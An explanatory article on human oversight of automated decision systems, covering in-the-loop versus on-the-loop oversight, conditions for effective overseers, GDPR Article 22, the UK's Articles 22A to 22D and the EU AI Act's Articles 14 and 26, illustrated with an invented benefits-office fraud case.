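# Human oversight of AI systems: whether people can intervene, override and be held responsible

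## What human oversight of AI is and why it is asked for

Human oversight of an AI system is supervision by at least one person who has the authority to influence how the system runs or what its outputs lead to. This definition follows the interdisciplinary paper *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). Legislators and ethics bodies ask for such oversight where AI systems help to decide on welfare claims, diagnoses, job applications and loans. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to earlier uses in aviation, where a person had to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons, where a person had to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning, where people's responses were used to train the model. The phrase still carries all of these meanings, so people who agree that a human should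 be in the loop may have quite different roles in mind.

An invented example illustrates the terms. A benefits office has bought a system that compares claims with wage and tax records and flags those that look like fraud. Each flag goes to a caseworker, and the payment is suspended only if she presses "confirm". If she presses "reject", the payment goes out. She receives about ninety flags in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, so she has about five minutes for each. One of today's flags concerns a cleaner whose employer paid his March and April wages together at the end of April. The system has wrongly classed the double payment as concealed income, and if the caseworker confirms the flag, he will miss his rent.

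The caseworker is the overseer, the person whose job is to supervise the system or review its outputs. When she presses "reject", she overrides the system. An override is any act by which a person rejects, changes or reverses an output.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

She is also a human in the loop, because no payment stops until she acts. If the office changed the software so that flagged payments stopped automatically at midnight unless a caseworker watching the queue stepped in, she would be a human on the loop. The head of the agency decides whether to use a fraud system, which kinds of claim it covers, and how much discretion the staff keep. Policy documents call this position human in command.

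The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes oversight by a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. A human in the loop intervenes in every decision cycle, which the Commission considered "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. A human on the loop has a say in the system's design and monitors it once it is running. A human in command also considers the system's economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and may decide not to use it. The Commission added that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

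Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that approving a decision and vetoing one are different in kind. With a human in the loop, the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. With a human on the loop, the process produces decisions by default, and the person can prevent or alter them. An influential scale of automation puts the two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if the second were just a little more automatic. But if the caseworker is off sick, a system with a human in the loop leaves the flags to pile up and everybody gets paid, while in a system with a human on the loop everybody with a flag loses the money.

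When a person on the loop checks the system also affects what they can prevent. They may watch decisions as they happen, or read the logs once a week and have the settings corrected. A weekly review can prevent the same mistake for next month's claimants, but by then the cleaner's payment has already stopped.

Baum and Laux argue that having to click "approve" on every case does not in itself make a person an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who has had systematic preparation, is in a position to monitor and intervene, and substantially reduces the risks that the AI creates. The role lies outside the process that it checks. The caseworker is part of that process, so she becomes an overseer in their sense only if she also steps back and watches how the system behaves. Sterz and colleagues use a looser definition that covers her as she is. The disagreement is partly about words,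 but it also reflects a sound practical worry that someone whose job is to keep cases moving is badly placed to ask whether the process makes sense.

Baum and Laux think that an alert person with a veto may protect people better than a bored one who has to click to approve each decision. This contradicts a common ranking, used in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which reserves the on-the-loop arrangement for low-risk systems and puts a human in the loop where the stakes are higher. Baum and Laux argue from the structure of the two arrangements, without measurements, but their argument is enough to show that putting a human in the loop doesn't guarantee closer scrutiny.

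### Why people want a person there

The commonest reason is errors. A person may catch what the system got wrong, as the caseworker could with the cleaner's double wage.

Another reason for oversight is accountability. If a named official confirmed the suspension, the cleaner knows whose decision he is contesting, and the agency cannot blame the software.

People also want officials to treat them as individuals. Sterz and colleagues report the hope that humans judge individual or unusual cases better than a system does. A separate argument is that a purely mechanical verdict offends a person's dignity even when it is correct.

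Another reason for human oversight is legitimacy. A public body withholds money under powers that the law gives to its officials, and on this view the decision has authority only if one of those officials really made it.

Oversight can easily serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A caseworker who caught no errors might still give the cleaner a name to put on his appeal. A reviewer in a contractor's back office who was excellent at catching errors but unknown to claimants would do very little for legitimacy. Evidence that overseers miss mistakes therefore greatly weakens the argument from errors but barely affects the argument from dignity.

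Critics say the evidence does not support the hopes placed in human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that most research finds people unable to provide the protection these policies expect of them, and that unfounded faith in overseers creates a false sense of security and takes pressure off the vendors and policymakers who chose the system. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue that "human in the loop" has become a way to make a system sound safe, much as companies use green language to sound environmentally friendly. Neither criticism shows that oversight is useless, but both bear on whether a system should be fixed before people are asked to oversee it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says in its *Checklist on human intervention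 on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes has a design fault and should not go into production until that fault is fixed. If the caseworker rejects half of her flags, for example, the office mainly needs a better system.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask when a person can reliably do that. Some action must be available that averts the risk, and the person must be able to carry it out, know that it is called for, and want to do it. From this they derive four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four. They leave competence off the list because they regard it as something that helps a person meet the conditions.

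**Causal power** is the ability to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, which for an overseer means the system or its effects. An overseer who can only watch lacks it, as does one who has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Suppose the "reject" button in the benefits office only writes a line in a log that no other program reads, and the payment stops at midnight regardless. The caseworker has the cleaner's payslip in front of her, is wide awake and wants him to get his money, but he still misses his rent because pressing the button does not keep the payment going.

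**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation in which one has to decide. The overseer needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to, though her knowledge need not be perfect. If the button works but the payslip is missing, she sees only a name, a claim number and a fraud score of 87 out of 100. She can reject the flag, she is attentive, and she does not want to punish an honest man, but she cannot tell from the screen that he is honest.

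**Self-control** is the ability to choose any course of action the situation offers and carry it out. Among the things that can impair it, Sterz and colleagues mention sleep deprivation, intoxication, and work so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. A reflex does not necessarily show a lack of self-control. In their view, somebody who slams a stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague has made a real decision. The caseworker, by contrast, lacks self-control when, at the end of a double shift, she reads the payslip, sees that the flag is wrong and means to reject it, but presses "confirm" out of habit, as she has 150 times since the morning. In real offices this failure seldom occurs alone, because an exhausted person also reads less carefully.

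**Fitting intentions** are those that suit the role. An overseer has to want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. The paper's counterexample is a racist who supervises a university admissions system and overwrites the high rankings of applicants of colour. The caseworker in the benefits office could fail this condition for a more ordinary reason. If she is eleven short of a monthly target for suspended payments, she may confirm the flag even though she sees that the cleaner is innocent.

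Something close to this happened in Australia between 2016 and 2019, when the Robodebt scheme matched tax data against the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but that many passed them on without proper review, under policies and targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS uses the case as an example of the condition on intentions. One could equally say that management had the wrong intentions and staff took them on, which is a reason not to read this condition as a test of individual character.

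The same EDPS paper adopts the four conditions but, without comment, replaces Sterz and colleagues' "self-control" with "agency", which it explains as being able to override the system when appropriate. The change affects a caseworker who is clear-headed and has a working override button, but expects a reprimand if she trusts her judgment and uses it. Under the EDPS's version, she lacks agency. Sterz and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which an overseer must file a report after every override and keeps quiet because she fears she could not justify herself. They treat her reluctance as a problem of intentions. The EDPS's version seems more useful for inspecting an office, since it directs attention to the manager who issues the reprimand.

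### The link to moral responsibility

Sterz and colleagues also claim that the first three conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) together amount to moral responsibility. Most philosophical accounts of responsibility require a causal link between the person and the event, sufficient knowledge, and a degree of autonomy. In line with these accounts, Sterz and colleagues define a person as morally responsible for some aspect of the world if and only if she has the power to affect it, knows enough about her situation, and can choose any course open to her and carry it out. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

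Under the formula, a caseworker at the benefits office is not responsible for the cleaner's missed rent if her rejections are logged but have no effect, if she saw only a score, or if her hand slipped at the end of a double shift. The caseworker with the target is responsible, which is why people would blame her. The office cannot make someone responsible just by putting her name on the form. It has to provide a button that works, the evidence and a bearable shift, and if it knowingly fails to, it is at least partly responsible itself. The definition allows several people to be responsible for the same harm.

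The equivalence may seem trivial, since Sterz and colleagues define responsibility in the same terms they used for oversight. A harder problem is that people commonly blame one another for not knowing what they ought to have found out. If the caseworker could have opened the payslip with one click and did not bother, she lacked knowledge, but few would excuse her. The definition can still hold her responsible for not opening the payslip, because she had the power, knowledge and self-control to open it. But someone then has to reconstruct what she did click by click, so the definition no longer gives a quick verdict. Sterz and colleagues also warn against applying their definition in law, where responsibility means different things in different fields.

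Another difficulty is the meaning of "effective". The four conditions describe the overseer and her circumstances, but in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A caseworker could meet all four conditions and still reject more correct flags than incorrect ones, unless "sufficient knowledge" is taken to mean being right. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague because overseeing a factory robot requires different things from overseeing an admissions tool. They concede that much of the link between working conditions and good oversight still needs empirical study.

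### From the right to override to the ability

From 2014 to 2019, the EDPS reports, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. The rules allowed advisers to change the result, but advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Gaube and colleagues consider this kind of arrangement the most worrying, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

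For the cleaner to get his rent, the caseworker's override has to meet five conditions. She must notice that something is off about the flag, despite automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking it. She must judge the case correctly, which requires the payslip and some idea of how employers pay people. She must be free to act on her judgement; the EDPS's checklist includes whether operators can halt an entire system without risk of reprisal. She must act before the payment date and within her five minutes; the checklist also includes a cap on the workload of each shift. Finally, she must answer for the result, to the cleaner if she confirmed the flag and to an auditor if she rejected it and he turns out to have been cheating. How she is held responsible affects the other conditions. If the office requires written reasons only when she overrides, confirming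 is safer for her, even when she believes the flag is wrong.

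## Laws that ask whether a person took part in the decision

The best-known legal rule on human involvement is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. It protects people against important decisions that software takes alone. Such rules are much older than today's AI. France restricted automated decisions by courts and public authorities in 1978, and the EU's 1995 data protection directive contained a forerunner of Article 22. How these rules apply depends largely on whether a person took part in the decision, so it matters in law whether the caseworker really decided to suspend the cleaner's payment or merely pressed a button.

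### How Article 22 works

Article 22 covers decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health, reliability or finances. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without human intervention. Automatically stopping someone's benefits would also qualify, but a bad film recommendation would not.

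Suppose the benefits office lets flagged payments stop automatically at midnight and nobody looks at the cleaner's flag. Article 22 then applies, and the office needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A welfare agency would normally need a law, while a bank could try to rely on the contract or on consent. Tighter limits apply to especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

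A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards, so whether and how the cleaner could get a person to intervene would depend on the statute authorising the fraud system.

This human intervention comes after the decision. The GDPR gives an organisation a month to tell people what it has done about such a request, and up to two more months for complex requests. Even a caseworker who fully corrected the decision in the fourth week would be too late to help the cleaner pay the rent on time.

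Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 is a ban or only a right to object. Its wording, a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, could mean that the software may run until somebody complains. The EU Court of Justice has since interpreted the article as a prohibition in principle, which protects even people who have never heard of it. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise describes the present rule as a general ban with listed exceptions.

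### The trouble with "solely"

If the caseworker confirms all ninety of her flags without opening any payslips, a person has taken part in every suspension. Read literally, Article 22 would not cover these decisions, because none rests solely on automated processing. The office would not need an exception, and the cleaner could not use the article to demand human intervention, because the caseworker's confirmation would already count.

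Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi described this loophole in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), before the GDPR began to apply. An office that automates openly takes on legal duties, so it has an incentive to pay someone to click "approve", which may let it escape those duties while giving claimants no better protection. Such token review is plausible, because Green's survey of 41 oversight policies found that many rely on abilities people do not reliably have.

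In joint guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities tried to close the loophole. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This is a sensible reading of the article, but guidelines do not bind courts, and these did not settle how outsiders could find out what the reviewer had done.

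### Scores, and reviewers who only sign

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a related way of avoiding these laws, in a case about the German credit information agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA about the data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

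The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The judges reasoned that the agency, which can explain the score, would otherwise owe nobody an explanation, and that the lender cannot explain the score even though it takes the formal decision. The German court that referred the case had observed that lenders refuse almost every loan applicant whose score is too low.

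The ruling makes it harder to avoid these laws by pointing to the person who acts last. If an outside contractor supplied the fraud score of 87 and caseworkers nearly always followed it, the score itself could count as the decision under the same reasoning, although the judgment was about contracts and extending it to welfare is a guess. The Court did not say how much a decision must rely on a score to meet the "strongly" test, so a lender that weighs the score with nine other factors could argue either way. The duties also fall on an agency that can correct a wrong entry in its records but cannot grant the loan.

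In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on disputes between drivers and the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud. It said that employees in a specialist team had examined the cases, and in 2021 a lower court had accepted this as human involvement. The appeal court disagreed, holding that Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was much more than symbolic, so the closures counted as automated decisions.

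It mattered that Uber had to give the explanation, because a driver or a benefit claimant sees only the outcome. Even the office's own figures can be misleading. If the log shows that the caseworker confirms 98 percent of her flags, she may be approving them without review, or she may be carefully reviewing the output of an excellent system. To tell which, a court would have to know how long she spent on each flag, what was on her screen, and what happened to her when she rejected one.

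### The UK's four articles

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Parliament added closely matching provisions to the part of the Data Protection Act 2018 that governs police and other law enforcement bodies.

The rule covers solely automated decisions, which **Article 22A** defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The presence of the caseworker who confirms flags without reading them is no longer enough to take a decision outside the rule, and the more her answer repeats the fraud score, the weaker the office's claim that she was meaningfully involved. As in the EU, the decision must also have a legal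 or similarly significant effect. The law enforcement version is narrower because the effect must be adverse.

Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, an organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law. Article 22B also stops organisations from relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance.

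Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under the police version, a force may withhold all of these safeguards where, for example, telling a suspect would spoil an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The reviewer has to do this without hearing from the person affected, who is the person most likely to know what the software got wrong.

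Article 22D lets ministers refine the rules by regulation. In the law enforcement version, the Secretary of State may declare that there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case, and may add to the safeguards. Parliament must approve such regulations. Ministers could use the power to close loopholes quickly, for instance by declaring that a five-second look at a screen never counts as meaningful involvement, but they could also use it to declare a cursory review sufficient.

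Together, the four articles set a stricter test than the EU text for what counts as a human decision, but allow more automation. For ordinary personal data, an organisation no longer needs a contract, consent or an authorising law before it lets software decide alone. It still needs a lawful basis, as with any use of personal data. Inside Privacy quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

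This approach has some merit because it gives employers less reason to stage a human review. Staging one can get an employer out of a ban, but under the UK rules it avoids only four safeguards, which are fairly cheap to provide. The drawback is that more of the work falls on the person affected. The cleaner has to learn that software stopped his payment, understand that he may object, and do so while he is short of money. Whether people are owed a human decision at all is a separate dispute, and under this reform they are not for most ordinary data.

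### What the ICO counts as meaningful

The Act does not define "meaningful", so much depends on how the regulator interprets the word. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published as a draft on 31 March, is its first detailed interpretation of the new articles. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the text was still marked as a draft on the ICO's website in mid-June. The ICO intends the guidance to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

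The draft requires human involvement to be active. Inside Privacy reports that one of the criteria for a meaningful review is that the reviewer has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A caseworker who knows that 87 is a high score, but not that the system misreads double wages, would probably not meet that criterion.

The ICO also says that designing or building a system does not in itself count as meaningful involvement. Designers finish their work before any real decision exists, so they cannot directly influence a particular outcome. This matters for people on the loop, who help to design a system and then monitor it. If the benefits office's system stops payments at midnight and an official reads the logs every Friday, she may oversee the system very well, but she took no part in the decision to suspend the cleaner's payments.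 On the ICO's reasoning, his case is solely automated and he is entitled to the safeguards.

Under the draft, software that only applies a rule a person has already set, such as accepting one type of payment card and declining another, does not count as making a "decision". The same decision can affect some people more than others. For example, freezing a bank account does much more harm to someone who has no other account than to someone who has three. The ICO therefore encourages organisations to give the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell whom the decision will seriously affect.

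This leaves organisations to judge whether a person took part in their decisions, and they may well judge in their own favour. The ICO found that many employers said their recruitment tools only supported decisions, when often no person was meaningfully involved.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took up the point in a report of 14 September 2026. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. The caseworker currently sees the score of 87 first, so to meet this demanding standard the office might have to show her the payslip before the score.

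Crick, chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on her judgment in the time available. He also points out that the person affected by the decision may not know that AI played any part in it. The committee's wider proposals include a risk-based AI bill and an independent statutory oversight body. These are recommendations to the government and have not changed the law.

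### The EU's attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own revision of Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the wording. The revision would replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes this as a change from a right to a provision on when automation is permitted.

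That change may be smaller than it sounds, since a rule that allows something only in three cases still forbids it in all others. The more important amendment would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Today a customer can argue that a bank did not need to let software refuse a loan, because a loan officer could have read the application. Under the proposal that argument would fail. Under the explanatory recital, the bank would only have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

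Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could then become lawful simply because a company had built its business model around it. The Commission defends the proposal on grounds of legal certainty. It has a point, because a human could take almost any decision, so the present contract exception, read strictly, would cover almost nothing. However, neither side's version changes the word "solely", so the proposal would not have addressed the problem of the nominal reviewer.

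EU governments disliked the proposed change to Article 22. In February 2026 the Council, where they negotiate, began work on a draft from the Cypriot presidency. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in March that the change was "no longer present" in the draft. *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, also reported the deletion and stressed that the draft was only a first signal.

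The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary of the GDPR amendments lists none to Article 22. This is consistent with the earlier deletion but does not prove it, because the summary may be incomplete. Talks on the final text can start only when the European Parliament has its own position. Its members have tabled many amendments, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 on the GDPR and online privacy for its *Ranking*. Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply.

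California added a law of the same type in September 2026, on firing decisions that AI makes alone. Any such law is hard to apply when the company can point to an employee who approved the dismissal but the worker doubts that the employee decided anything, as in the case that Uber's drivers brought in Amsterdam.

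## Laws that ask whether a person can override the system

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI much as EU law regulates other products that can hurt people, by placing duties on those who make a system and those who use it. Article 14, its rule on human oversight, covers high-risk systems, meaning those with uses that the Act lists as risky to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists software that sorts CVs and some systems that control access to essential public services as examples. The benefits office's fraud system would very probably be high-risk.

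An organisation can keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person take part in it, but doing so does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class. The law firm Arthur Cox reports the European Commission's view, in draft guidelines of May 2026, that human involvement does not change what a system is for and so does not affect its classification. A high-risk system must still be one that a person can oversee, even if the organisation hires that person only to click "confirm".

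These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a companion to the proposal that would rewrite Article 22. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a grace period for systems already on the market, so an office that has bought its fraud software may have longer to comply.

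### What the provider must build

Article 14 binds the provider, the body that develops a system or places it on the market. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. This includes risks from foreseeable misuse. A provider that knows how busy benefits offices are can arguably foresee that staff will confirm the system's flags without reading them, and would have to design the system to guard against this.

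How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build measures into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. In the fraud system, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows the payslip next to the flag, and a measure for the deployer might be a daily limit on the flags each caseworker handles. The Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that they cannot override.

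Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. The caseworker would need to know that it misreads two wages paid in one month, and to notice if the number of flags doubled after a software update.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A fraud score of 87 might mean that 87 in 100 such claims turn out to be fraudulent, or only that this claim looks more suspicious than 87 percent of the others. If few claimants cheat, most claims with an 87 of the latter kind will be honest.
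- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The caseworker could ignore the score and read the file, reject the flag, or restore a payment that has already stopped.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. It is fairly clear what a safe state is for a robot arm. If stopping the fraud system froze every pending payment, however, the cleaner would still miss his rent.

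The list gives the overseer power over the outcome and knowledge, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. It does little for the other two, self-control and fitting intentions, because software can't shorten a double shift or withdraw a monthly target for suspended payments.

Article 14 also does not settle whether a person should approve each output or watch a system that runs by itself, and it leaves room for several forms of oversight. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) recounts that the Commission listed these in a 2020 White Paper: a person could validate an output before it took effect, review it afterwards, or watch the system live and switch it off, and designers could set limits in advance.

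### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which is recognising people at a distance, such as by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two such people must each confirm the match before staff can turn the visitor away because of it.

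The word "separately" matters because a guard who can see that his colleague has already pressed "match" may simply agree with her, leaving the visitor with little more than one check.

The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the check where errors do the most harm. Under Article 26, police who search recorded footage for a suspect still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's match.

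### The person whom the deployer must supply

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the body that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor how the system runs. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

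The provider supplies a working "reject" button and an explanation of the score, and the office supplies a caseworker who knows how to use them and has the authority to do so. One organisation can have both duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a deployer becomes a provider if it uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. A benefits office that set up an ordinary chatbot to pick out suspicious claims could therefore be responsible for the design as well as the staffing.

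The chain of companies behind a system can also be longer. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a hiring system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. The provider of the hiring system has to show that the whole system complies, but it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. The recruiter at the end of the chain then struggles to oversee the system, because the provider cannot tell her about limitations it does not know about.

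### When the workplace discourages overrides

Suppose the fraud system meets every part of Article 14. The "reject" button works, the payslip is on the screen, and the caseworker has had two days of training. But each Friday her manager circulates the names of the five people who rejected the most flags and asks them to explain themselves. After a month, she rejects only the flags she is certain she can defend.

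The provider has done its part. The better reading seems to be that the office may not punish caseworkers for using their authority, since "authority" and "support" would otherwise mean very little. The office will point out that the caseworker has authority to reject any flag, and that Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organise its own resources and activities. But the Act grants that freedom "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's oversight measures, which is hard to reconcile with a practice that defeats them. No court has tested this reading, because the duties do not apply yet. A breach would be much easier to show for an outright ban on overrides, such as some managers imposed in Poland's employment service, than for the Friday list.

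A provider could narrow the gap through its instructions, which the deployer has to follow. For example, it could limit the number of flags per shift or forbid managers to use override counts to assess staff. But it has little commercial reason to do so if its customers bought the software to get through claims faster.

Inspectors would also have to find out what happens to staff who override the system. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reports that compliance teams often point to an organisational chart as sufficient evidence of human oversight. A chart shows who may override the system, but not how they are treated afterwards. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says how to meet or enforce the Act's requirement for a competent, trained person with authority. That goes too far, because Article 14 lists five things overseers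 must be able to do, and providers who breach it face fines. But neither Article 14 nor that requirement includes a rule on how managers must treat staff who override the system.

### Taking part in a decision and correcting it

Baum and Laux's distinction between approving and vetoing helps explain how Article 14 differs from Article 22. They call the approver's role constitutive, like a gate, and the role of a person with a veto corrective, like a switch. A person whose signature is compulsory has a constitutive role, even if signing has become routine.

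A person can correct a decision after a delay. If the office collects the day's flags and a monitor reviews them at four o'clock, she can still keep a payment from stopping at midnight. A person can also correct a process in advance by setting limits on what the system may do and revising them based on its results. The head of the office might bar the system from stopping any payment because someone received two wages in one month, and check each quarter whether that rule still makes sense.

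As worded, Article 22 depends on whether a person was present in the decision. Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring a person who is prepared and able to correct the system. They conclude that well-run oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the mere presence of a person, which is all Article 22 seems to require.

Suppose ten of the day's ninety flags are wrong, including the cleaner's. If the caseworker has to confirm each flag and confirms all ninety without opening a payslip, ten people wrongly lose their money. Suppose instead that payments stop at midnight unless a monitor intervenes. She knows about the double-wage error, so she searches the queue for claimants with two wages in one month and finds six of the ten, including the cleaner. She releases their payments, and four people wrongly lose their money instead of ten, although she intervened in only six of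 the ninety cases.

But this compares a good monitor with a bad approver. With the same training and enough time, the approver would also find the six, and she might catch some of the other four, whose payslips the monitor never opened. Baum and Laux's claim therefore holds only when the monitor is well prepared and the approver is perfunctory. It does show that an inspector cannot tell how well a person protects claimants just from her place in the process.

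Article 14 also fits the corrective model less neatly than Baum and Laux's contrast suggests. It singles out automation bias in systems that give people information or recommendations for their own decisions, so it covers overseers who make the decision themselves. The two-person biometric check is a gate, because no one may act on a match until two people have confirmed it. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to interpret the Act's terms, and their distinction is more useful for inspecting an office than for summarizing the two laws.

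The office cannot choose one law over the other. If it turned the caseworker into a monitor, Article 22 would apply to every suspension she had no part in. Articles 14 and 26 do not let the cleaner demand that somebody look at his case, so he would need to rely on Article 22 or the statute behind the fraud system.

Often the same person has to approve cases and monitor the system. Baum and Laux warn that this creates conflicts of interest and makes automation bias more likely. They suggest adding an independent person at another level who looks for patterns across cases, or designing the software to show when the approver's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. In the benefits office, a supervisor outside the team could review a month of flags and find that the double-wage error keeps recurring, even though the caseworker may have seen it only twice.

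### How effective is "effective"?

The Act sets no figure for how often a monitor must succeed for oversight to count as effective, such as rescuing six people out of ten, and gives no method for measuring it. Baum and Laux concede that there is no "ground truth for 'safe enough'", since effectiveness depends on the technology, the person and the setting together. Griesel and Matschak, writing about the draft Act, found it unclear how anyone could meet such demanding requirements in software built to save money by deciding on its own. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works, so an office that passes a checklist might well fail an experiment.

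Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias. But the article requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. It does not expressly require anyone to reduce it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to put a notice in the manual. The caseworker could read and understand that notice and still confirm every flag.

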